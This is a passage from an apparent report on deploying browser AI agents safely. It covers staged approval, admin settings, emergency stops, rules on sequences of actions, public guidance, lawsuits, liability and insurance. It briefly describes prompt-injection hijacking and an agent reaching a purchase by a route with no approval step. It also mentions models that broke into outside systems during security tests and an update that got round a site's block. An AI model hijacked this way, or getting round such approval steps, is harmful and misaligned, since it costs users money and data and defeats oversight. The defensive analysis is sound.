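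The company would also have to ask employees, who have a reason to lie. One solution is a list experiment. Half of the employees, chosen at random, see a list of four common habits and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list plus a fifth item, "I use an AI agent that the company hasn't approved." If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second group's is 1.7, about 20% of employees use one, and no individual has admitted to it. The method needs thousands of participants because small differences between averages can easily be due to chance.

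The company could record how many accounts an agent was able to reach and what it could have done in them. Counting actual losses would not work, because they are too rare to differ reliably between two sets of offices in six months.

Security vendors could provide part of the answer without a new experiment. Cyberhaven already records which programs employees download at hundreds of companies. It could ask each customer when it began blocking the tool, then compare the change in downloads with the change at companies without a block, as the economists did with Italy. This would miss phones and home computers, but it would show how well blocks work on machines that employers control.

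## Staged approval inside organisations

A company can approve browser agents in stages instead of blocking them or letting everyone use them for everything. It begins with a few users and low-risk tasks, and widens permission only when stated conditions are met. The limits at each stage protect against undiscovered flaws only if they hold no matter how an attacker takes control of the agent.

### From reading to full use

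The most cautious use lets an agent read pages and answer questions, but not click or type. No attack can make such an agent press a buy button, but it can still give a false answer, as when HashJack made assistants display an attacker's phone number as a bank's. The vendor still receives the page text, and data may leak through any web address the agent can open.

An agent that acts only while logged out can fill in forms, but it can't search the user's inbox or charge a saved card. An attacker who exploits a new flaw can get at most what the user typed into the request, unless the flaw lets them reach the rest of the computer from the browser. The agent could still harm outsiders. Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and keeping an agent out of its user's accounts would not prevent that.

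An allowlist names the only sites an agent may use. It stops any attack that begins on an unlisted page or sends data to one, so an agent limited to a few suppliers' sites would not have opened the puzzle page in the BioShocking attack. An attack can still come from a comment or message on a permitted site, and data can still be stolen without leaving that site. A good list therefore excludes sites, such as webmail, that both hold private data and display text from strangers.

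A separate account or machine protects against the widest range of unknown flaws, even flaws in the browser itself, because an attacker can take only what that account or machine holds. If the machine has no other extensions, attacks like BragJack cannot start. Companies can rent the separate machine. AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies* describes a browser that runs in Amazon's cloud under rules that only an administrator can change. But the agent needs some access to be useful, so the company has to decide what it could bear to lose and give the agent access to no more than that.

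Human approval for purchases and messages catches failures that are visible at the last step, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, whether an attack or a mistake caused them. It does not stop the agent from copying data earlier in the task. It also fails if the agent finds a route without an approval step, as Atlas did when it had Amazon's shopping assistant complete a purchase.

Under full use, the agent works in the employee's own accounts without these limits. The company then relies on the vendor's protections and on noticing damage in time to repair it.

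These options can't be strictly ranked by risk. An agent that only reads may be a bigger risk on a payroll page than an agent that clicks freely around a public shop. Companies can combine the limits, and one weak limit often stops what another misses. For example, giving the agent a separate account and restricting it to an allowlisted site limits the damage from both a hijacked agent and a stolen password.

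### Gartner's conditions for a pilot

Gartner's Dennis Xu recommended blocking first, but in Computer Weekly he also set out how to run a pilot. The users should have high "AI literacy" and use the agent only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications. They should watch it closely as it moves around websites and stop it immediately if it behaves erratically. Xu also advised companies to switch off data retention, tell users to delete stored histories regularly, and decide deliberately whether to let the agent connect to company email.

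The ban on sensitive data is the most useful of these conditions against unknown flaws, because it works even if nobody notices the attack. Watching the agent is much less effective, because a user can see it choose the wrong flight but not the white text on a white page that caused the mistake. An agent can also copy a message faster than anyone can react, and constant watching uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

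Choosing AI-literate users makes the pilot safer but less informative. If ten enthusiasts in the IT department have no trouble, the company has learned little about what will happen when the sales team gets the same tool. Xu's conditions also don't include a length for the pilot or a result that would count as success.

### The settings administrators have

Xu expected pilot users to adjust many settings themselves until vendors offered central management. The main vendors now offer it and describe it in their help pages for administrators: Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* and OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*.

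| Product | Sites | Users | When a person has to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto browse in Chrome | Lists of allowed and blocked sites | Departments or groups | Contracts, payments and mass emails |
| Copilot in Edge | Only sites the company has listed | Groups | Signing in, and the final save or submit |
| Claude in Chrome | Lists of allowed and blocked sites | Everyone, or chosen roles on the Enterprise plan | Each new site, and some actions every time |
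| ChatGPT and Codex | Allow or block by default, with exceptions | Everyone or groups | Each new site, for one request or one conversation |

The stopping points for Chrome come from a secondary account, Okoone's *Enterprise AI agents create an authority problem*. Google's help page for users says only that Gemini may ask. Google has also been inconsistent about who can use the feature. In May 2026 its help page for administrators still said that auto browse was unavailable to employer-managed accounts, but Google Cloud has announced it for eligible business customers in the United States. Edge's agent was in limited preview that month, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026), and customers in the European Economic Area could not join.

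Edge has the most cautious starting point, because the agent does nothing until an administrator lists at least one site. Microsoft offers a list of common work sites, but an administrator can also remove the protection by entering an asterisk, which allows every site. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommends starting with a short list. Anthropic also recommends a restrictive list, which companies can expand as they "become comfortable" with the extension, a condition that is no easier to check than Gartner's "more secure and reliable".

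Several details could catch an administrator out:

- **Defaults change.** In August 2026, Anthropic kept its Chrome extension off by default for Enterprise customers. By November it was on, unless the customer had already disabled it. An administrator who relied on the old default may not have noticed.
- **Site rules cover whole sites.** Microsoft ignores anything after the host name, and OpenAI's rules also apply to an origin, not a page. A company that allows its code-hosting site for one harmless project therefore allows every project the user can open there.
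- **One policy can cancel another.** OpenAI processes policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can set one to stop the process when it matches. If the policy for a pilot group does this, the group escapes the company's general restrictions.
- **A "separate" browser can inherit logins.** Claude's built-in browser starts without the user's accounts, but Anthropic lets employees import cookies from their usual browser unless an administrator forbids it. Forbidding it later doesn't remove cookies already imported, and employees can still sign in by hand.
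- **Software may do the approving.** OpenAI's auto-review feature can check eligible actions automatically. A company that wants a person to look at every purchase has to turn this off, and also stop employees from saving an "Always allow" approval.

Companies should therefore set every option explicitly, even where the default already suits them, and check the settings again after each major update. Logging in is the hardest thing to control because none of these pages describes a switch that keeps the agent signed out everywhere. A company can come closest by allowing only sites where its employees have no accounts.

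Changed settings also take time to reach users. Microsoft warns that this can take up to 90 minutes, and Google up to 24 hours, though a few minutes is typical. A hijacked agent that acts every five seconds can take 1,080 actions in 90 minutes.

### Models as insider risks

In a post on 10 October 2026 called "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a faster way to stop an agent. Under his proposal, an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes him as writing that companies "must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start".

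Security teams use "insider risk" for harm done by someone who already has legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a paper from June 2026, applies this idea to AI models in government agencies. It quotes a definition that fits a hijacked browser agent well, because the insider may do the harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

Companies already limit what a dishonest employee can do, for instance by letting an accounts clerk prepare a payment that only a manager can release. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports that Nadella wants the same separation for AI, so that a model can recommend a transaction without the authority to carry it out. He would keep these controls outside the model, because a compromised model can't be trusted to enforce its own limits. He also called for tamper-proof records and independent audits.

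Copies of an agent are more likely than employees to misbehave all at once, because they may all obey the same planted instruction. An organisation therefore needs to limit what its agents can do in total, as well as what each one can do.

An emergency brake also can't undo what an agent has already done. It can stop the tenth payment but not recover the first nine. It works on failures of every kind, including those nobody has imagined, but only if someone notices that something is wrong, so it doesn't help with an undetected theft.

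Nadella's post gave his own views and, as The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out, announced no product, company policy, standard or timeline. Companies can still build a simple brake that suspends the accounts an agent uses and ends their open sessions. This is usually quicker than waiting for a browser setting to spread, and it doesn't depend on the agent's vendor.

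### Rules for sequences of actions

Most of the settings above treat each action separately. An administrator can allow an agent to read the customer database and to send email, but the two permissions together are enough to leak every customer's details. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that depend on what the agent has already done. Software outside the agent records the agent's steps and checks each new step against that record before allowing it.

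One of their rules prevents data from leaving the company. Each source of data has a sensitivity rating, and the software remembers the highest rating the agent has touched during the task. When the agent tries to send something outside, the rule gives a score:

score = highest sensitivity touched ÷ highest possible sensitivity

Suppose a company rates public pages 0, customer records 4 and payroll 5. An agent reads a supplier's public catalogue and then drafts an email to the supplier. The score is 0 ÷ 5 = 0, so the email goes out. If the agent also opens the customer database before drafting the email, the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the software pauses the task and asks a person. If the agent opens payroll, the score is 1, and the company might block the email. The company chooses the scores at which the software pauses or blocks.

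The rule applies equally whether a hidden comment, a malicious extension or the model's own mistake led to the email. It can therefore contain attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the data leaves by a route the software monitors. The leak from ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode went through a preview feature with separate restrictions, and a rule about emails would have missed it too.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives another case that separate checks would miss, in which an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. If a company requires approval only for payments of $5,000 or more, $24,000 leaves without review. The paper's design also lets later checks tighten a decision but never loosen it, so an attacker who fools one check can't use it to overrule another.

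Neither paper tests its proposal. Kaptein and Khan also work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system, so they have an interest in its success. They treat each score as the probability of a violation, but they acknowledge that nobody yet has the data to check those probabilities. Their formula for combining the scores has a further problem:

combined score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × …

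If 20 rules each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, and the software may stop an action that no single rule would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest having new rules only flag violations at first, and enforcing them once the company has seen how much ordinary work they would interrupt.

Software that enforces a company's rules can prevent an agent's action only if it checks the action beforehand. With a vendor's agent, the company may get only a log of what has already happened, so the same rules can reveal a leak but not stop it.

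### What a buyer can check

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows how little a buyer could learn from public information at the end of 2025. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, five of them browser-based. They used only public sources and correspondence with the developers, and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

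*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found published results from the developer's own safety tests for five of the 30 agents (17%), and documented outside testing for three. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The other system cards covered the underlying model, and contain little about an agent's memory, tools and approval steps. Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, so these figures measure how much developers disclose rather than how safe the agents are.

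Comet's entry in the index is among the least reassuring. The researchers rated each agent's independence from 1, where the user directs every step, to 5, where the user only observes. Comet scored 4 to 5, the highest of any agent. Once it started a task, the user could not easily intervene until it finished, which is the opposite of Nadella's brake. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet and no description of how Perplexity contains the damage if an attack succeeds. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself.

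The index stops at 31 December 2025, before Google released auto browse, and it includes Atlas, which no longer exists, so a buyer has to repeat the exercise with current products. Only the vendor can provide some facts, such as attack success rates with the safeguards on or the number of reported flaws still open. If a vendor won't answer, the buyer can assume the worst and keep the agent at an earlier stage.

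Buyers can check an agent's limits themselves, and this is the most useful check to make. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise companies to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A tester can simulate such an instruction by telling the agent directly to open a blocked site, upload a file or exceed a spending limit.

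If the agent merely refuses an action, the limit remains untested, so the tester has to try the same action by hand in the agent's account or find a record that the browser blocked it. A buyer can also measure how long it takes to stop the agent, and check the agent's log against a screen recording for missing actions.

### A policy for a 500-person firm

Suppose the purchasing team at a building supplies wholesaler with 500 employees wants an agent to compare prices and place routine orders. The firm starts on 11 January 2027. Its head of security is responsible for the policy, and the purchasing manager has to agree before each stage begins. All the numbers here are illustrative.

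| Stage | Users | What the agent may do | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Compare prices on public supplier sites, signed out, on separate machines | Six weeks of use, and every limit holds in testing |
| 2 | 30 | Fill carts on eight listed sites, in accounts made for the agent, with no saved card | Eight weeks of use, and IT can stop every agent within two minutes |
| 3 | 100 | Place orders of up to $500 a day per user, after a person approves each one | Users reject at least 36 of 40 wrong orders that IT slips in |
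| 4 | Anyone with a listed task | The same, with new sites and tasks added one at a time | Renewal at each review |

No stage gives the agent access to payroll, the firm's bank, administrators' tools or employees' own email. The other employees still can't use agents on work machines, but they can propose tasks for the list and try agents at home as long as they stay out of work accounts.

A few weeks without an incident are not enough to justify moving to the next stage. If ten people each give the agent five tasks every working day for six weeks, it completes 1,500 tasks. By the rule of three, finding no serious failures in those tasks is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.2%, even if the tasks are independent. At stage 3, 100 people would give the agent 120,000 tasks a year, and a 0.2% rate would mean 240 serious failures. The firm therefore relies mainly on tests of its limits,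 which show how much damage each failure could do.

The wrong orders at stage 3 measure whether approval works. IT occasionally replaces a genuine request with one for the wrong product or the wrong supplier, and cancels it if the user approves. Suppose users reject 36 of 40, or 90%. If an attack then makes all 100 agents request a fraudulent $500 order on the same day, the expected loss is

100 × 0.10 × $500 = **$5,000**

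Without approval, the loss would be $50,000. But 40 trials are a small sample, and the true rejection rate could be as low as 76%, which would make the loss $12,000. People may also miss a convincing fraud more often than a clumsy test. The firm therefore sets a combined limit of $10,000 a day on all the agents' cards, so that the most it can lose in a day doesn't depend on how carefully people read approval requests.

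The head of security and a deputy can each stop every agent without asking anyone, and every user can stop their own. They have to stop if any of these happens:

- An agent reaches a site or account outside its stage, even if no harm follows.
- An order or message goes out that nobody approved.
- The log is missing actions that the agent took.
- Researchers publish a flaw that the firm's limits would not contain, and the vendor has not fixed it.
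- A monthly drill takes longer than two minutes to stop all the agents.

Stopping the agents means suspending their accounts, ending their sessions and freezing their payment cards. If the organisation only closed the browser, a thief who had stolen a session cookie could still use it. The agents start again only after the head of security has written down what went wrong and tested the fix.

A product may also have to return to stage 1 after a vendor's update, because the earlier tests don't cover new abilities, such as reading other tabs. The purchasing team has to keep its ordinary ordering process working in case the vendor withdraws the agent. OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days' notice before it shut the browser down, which is little time to retrain a department.

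All permissions expire on 30 June 2027 unless the head of security renews them in writing. The block on everyone else expires on the same day and also needs a written reason to continue, so neither continues by default. In the review, the firm compares the hours the agents saved with the hours people spent supervising them. It also checks whether its limits would have contained each flaw that researchers have published since January. If the limits would have failed to contain several of these flaws, the firm goes back a stage, even if nobody has attacked it.

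## Public guidance, standards and law for agents

Public bodies have published advice on AI agents, most of it voluntary, and some older laws apply to agents too. Like Gartner's analysts, these bodies had to make recommendations about failures that nobody had seen yet. None of the main documents recommends banning agents as a class.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to widen an agent's access and independence in phases. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first. For example, a company could abolish a tedious form instead of having an agent fill it in.

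The agencies share much of Gartner's pessimism. They write that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Gartner's Dennis Xu recommended a block on similar grounds, but the agencies would accept an unpredictable agent if its owner can contain and undo the result.

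Several of their recommendations work regardless of what goes wrong:

- The organisation, not the agent, decides which actions need a person's approval.
- An agent automatically loses permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Staff can return the agent to an earlier version that worked.
- A person reviews any request to delete logs.

One of the agencies' scenarios could easily happen at the wholesaler. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's access. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

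The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. They don't define "low-risk" or set a date for revising their advice. Much of the guidance is for organisations that build or run their own agents. A company that uses Chrome's agent can follow the agencies' advice on access and approval, but not their advice to monitor the model's internal reasoning.

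### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide to help companies deploy agents responsibly. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that it is a best-practice guide. A company that ignores it therefore faces no penalty under the framework itself.

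The IMDA asks companies to assess and limit the risks before deployment, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, some users mainly need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what its limits are and which person to contact, while others need training to use agents well in their work.

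The framework addresses unforeseen failures mainly through revision. The IMDA published an updated version on 20 May, 118 days after the first, which is quick for a government document. The update covers agents from outside vendors and automation bias (people's tendency to trust software too readily), and it includes case studies from companies (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). But the IMDA relies on companies to volunteer feedback, and a company is more likely to offer a success for publication than an embarrassing failure.

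### NIST's work on security and identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards many companies follow voluntarily, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury described the work as an "emerging framework", and the launch documents impose no duties.

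Identity matters because a website usually receives only the user's cookie when an agent visits. With a shared identity standard, a hotel could learn that it was dealing with an agent, whom the agent worked for and how much it was allowed to spend. If something went wrong, the hotel could cut off the agent without locking out the customer, and investigators could distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. But the standard wouldn't prevent prompt injection, because a hijacked agent would still present a valid identity.

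NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for any kind of AI, addresses unknown risks directly. It recommends that organisations have procedures for responding to and recovering from a "previously unknown risk", and that they assign someone responsibility for switching off a system that doesn't work as intended. NIST expects to formally review the framework by 2028.

### The OWASP list

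OWASP, a non-profit foundation, has published lists of common security flaws for more than 20 years. OWASP (2025) released its first Top 10 for AI agents on 9 December 2025, the same month as Gartner's advice. OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed.

The ten risks on OWASP's list are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Nobody has to use the list, but a customer can write it into a contract and require the vendor to explain how its product deals with each risk. OWASP has no incident-reporting system for the list and can't recall a product. Its lists change when volunteers write new editions.

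### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. It applies to them mainly through the models they use and the tasks people give them.

Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A model behind a browser agent can therefore fall under the Act even when the agent is only booking a hotel. But "serious" means harm such as a death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so one stolen hotel payment would probably not have to be reported.

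The stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mostly by purpose. Comparing hotel prices isn't high-risk, but ranking job applicants can be. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants on LinkedIn may take on the legal duties of the system's provider.

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, which seems to leave out unknown ones. Other provisions cover unknown risks better. The systems must keep logs and let a person interrupt them, and providers must monitor them after release and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Authorities can order a system off the market if it breaks the rules, and can demand changes if it complies but turns out to be dangerous.

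These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives more time to write the technical standards companies need. But authorities will also go 16 more months without reports of new kinds of failure in high-risk uses, while agents are spreading quickly.

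### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

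The compact is a proposal, so it creates no duties yet. Its value for browser agents would depend on what governments count as an incident. Vendors knew about the HashJack flaw for months before the public did, but nobody had reported a victim, so a disclosure rule that covered only actual harm would have left customers just as uninformed.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website can refuse a company's agent even if the company follows all of this advice. Amazon has tried to refuse Perplexity's Comet, and its lawsuit led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on agents' access to websites, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

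Before suing, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents could not use its store. According to Amazon's account, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Perplexity also declined to give Comet a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

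Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves and respect a site's refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) raised concerns about the security of customers' data and also complained that Comet, Perplexity's browser, didn't let shoppers add products to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon could have both a genuine security concern and a commercial motive.

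Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, the trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Higher courts delayed the order, so it did not take effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). At the appeal hearing in June, a judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding it (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

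On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Comet sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user was the one accessing the site.

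They also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser. Courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the institute and two civil liberties groups had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading.

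The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for Comet's actions, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control what its customers do on the site.

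That footnote could prove expensive, as an earlier case shows. A company called hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn and persuaded the Ninth Circuit that the copying probably wasn't hacking. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

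Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, Meta's new agent, and told Muse's users that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

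In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on the user's own browser contacting Amazon, so its reasoning wouldn't protect Perplexity if Perplexity's servers contact Amazon when someone uses the assistant on a phone.

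### What permission from the user covers

A user's permission is therefore probably enough to protect an agent's maker from liability under the federal hacking law, at least in the western states and when the agent works through the user's own browser. But a website can still block the agent, close the user's account or sue for breach of contract.

The legal position is less certain for agents that run in a vendor's remote browser, because the vendor's computers contact the site. But a remote browser can keep an attacker away from the user's machine, so a company may have to choose between the design that limits damage more and the one a court has already considered.

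The case also creates a problem for NIST's work on identity. Comet was harder to block because it didn't identify itself. If identifying an agent mainly helps sites block it, vendors have a reason not to identify their agents, and sites will then find it harder to notice when an agent has been hijacked.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. Websites need the power to keep out hostile software, but they tend to claim more than they need. If every site could forbid agents in its terms, ordinary people might break a contract without knowing it. The wholesaler can avoid most of this trouble by asking its eight suppliers for permission before it adds them to the agent's list, and a supplier that wants the orders may well agree.

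### Who pays when a hijacked agent causes a loss

Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent buy $600 of gift cards with its user's credit card. The criminal who planted it is responsible but has probably disappeared, so someone else has to bear the loss.

In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. The law defines this as use by someone else who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The user would argue that the criminal made the $600 purchase. The card company could reply that the user gave the agent the card and told it to shop. The Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as the user's tool might help the card company, although the judges were interpreting a different law. Courts don't seem to have settled the question, so the user would lose $50 if their argument succeeded and $600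 if it failed.

Businesses have less protection. A card company that supplies ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree on different terms with it, so the wholesaler might have to bear the whole loss from its agents' cards. For bank transfers, a business generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent working in a properly signed-in account could pass such a procedure.

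Vendors try to make users bear any losses. Google says that users are responsible for what auto browse does, and Amazon alleges in its letter that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security. Users can still sue. In November 2026 two people brought a proposed class action against Perplexity over privacy rather than a hijacked agent, alleging that Comet recorded the websites they visited after they had switched off tracking (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*).

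To win a negligence claim over a hijacked agent, a user would generally have to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. A vendor that had published warnings about prompt injection would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. It would have a better defence if the agent was hijacked by a completely new kind of attack.

The EU's new product liability rules contain a similar defence. Unless a country opts out of it, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so the victim bears the loss. A vendor that still controls its product through updates can't rely only on what people knew at launch. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product, so victims don't have to prove negligence. But only individuals can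 claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of personal files, so the rules wouldn't cover the $600.

### Insurance

Insurance could cover losses that the law leaves victims to bear, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and property damage and would seldom have paid for stolen money. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors.

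Crime and cyber policies are more likely to cover losses from a hijacked agent, but older cases suggest that the wording will matter. In 2018 a federal appeals court made an insurer cover $4.8 million that employees of the software company Medidata had sent to a criminal after receiving faked emails. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit rejected a computer fraud claim by Pestmaster, a pest control company, because the company had authorised the transfers to a contractor that misused the money. An insurer could similarly argue that a company authorised its agent to make payments.

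Insurers also have a reason to fear agents that has little to do with the average loss. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year.

10,000 × 0.01 × $50,000 = **$5 million**

If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will claim in a typical year, and the insurer can plan to pay about $5 million. But if all the customers use the same agent, one planted instruction might work on everyone. In the extreme case, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $500 million. The average is still $5 million, but a $500 million bill might bankrupt the insurer. A company with browser agents should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers payments that an agent makes in a signed-in account.

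### Duties to report incidents

Some laws require companies to report incidents whatever the cause. Under the EU's data protection law, a company must generally tell the authorities about a leak of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This rule applies whether the leak came from a stolen laptop or from a previously unimagined kind of attack on an agent.

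Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software such as browsers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that criminals are actively exploiting a flaw in their product. This would arguably cover a working attack on a browser's agent. It wouldn't cover most of the flaws that researchers demonstrated in 2026, because no criminal was known to have used them.

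American rules are more scattered. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal information, and publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

All these duties begin only when someone notices the incident, and reports to authorities don't automatically reach the other companies that use the same product.

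| Instrument | Issuer | Legal force | Main duties or advice | Provision for unforeseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Six cyber agencies | None | Low-risk tasks, narrow access, human approval | Automatic limits, rollback, phased autonomy |
| Framework for agents, updated May 2026 | Singapore's IMDA | None | Limit risks, keep people accountable, train users | Revision from volunteers' feedback |
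| Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | NIST | None | None yet; work on security and identity | Older NIST framework asks for recovery plans |
| Top 10 for agents, December 2025 | OWASP | None, unless a contract adopts it | Address ten listed risks | New editions |
| AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | European Union | Binding, with fines | Risk management, logs, human oversight | Incident reports, recall, orders against compliant systems |
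| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since September 2026 | European Union | Binding, with fines | Report flaws that attackers exploit | A 24-hour warning, whatever the kind of flaw |
| Manchester Compact | Britain (proposed) | None yet | Oversight and independent checks | Disclosure of risks and incidents |

### Can a checklist cover unknown risks?

A common complaint about documents like these is that they can list only risks that are already known. The six cyber agencies partly agree, warning that existing lists, including an older OWASP one for language models, may miss attacks unique to agents.

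OWASP published its list for agents just before a year of new discoveries, so the list can serve as a rough test of the complaint. It had a heading for nearly everything that researchers found later. "Hijacked goals" covers the BioShocking puzzle and most planted instructions. "Poisoned memory" covers the false phone number that an agent could pick up from a fake bank's site. "Rogue agents" is a fair description of the models that broke into outside companies during security tests. Even the purchase that Atlas made through Amazon's Rufus fits loosely under misused tools.

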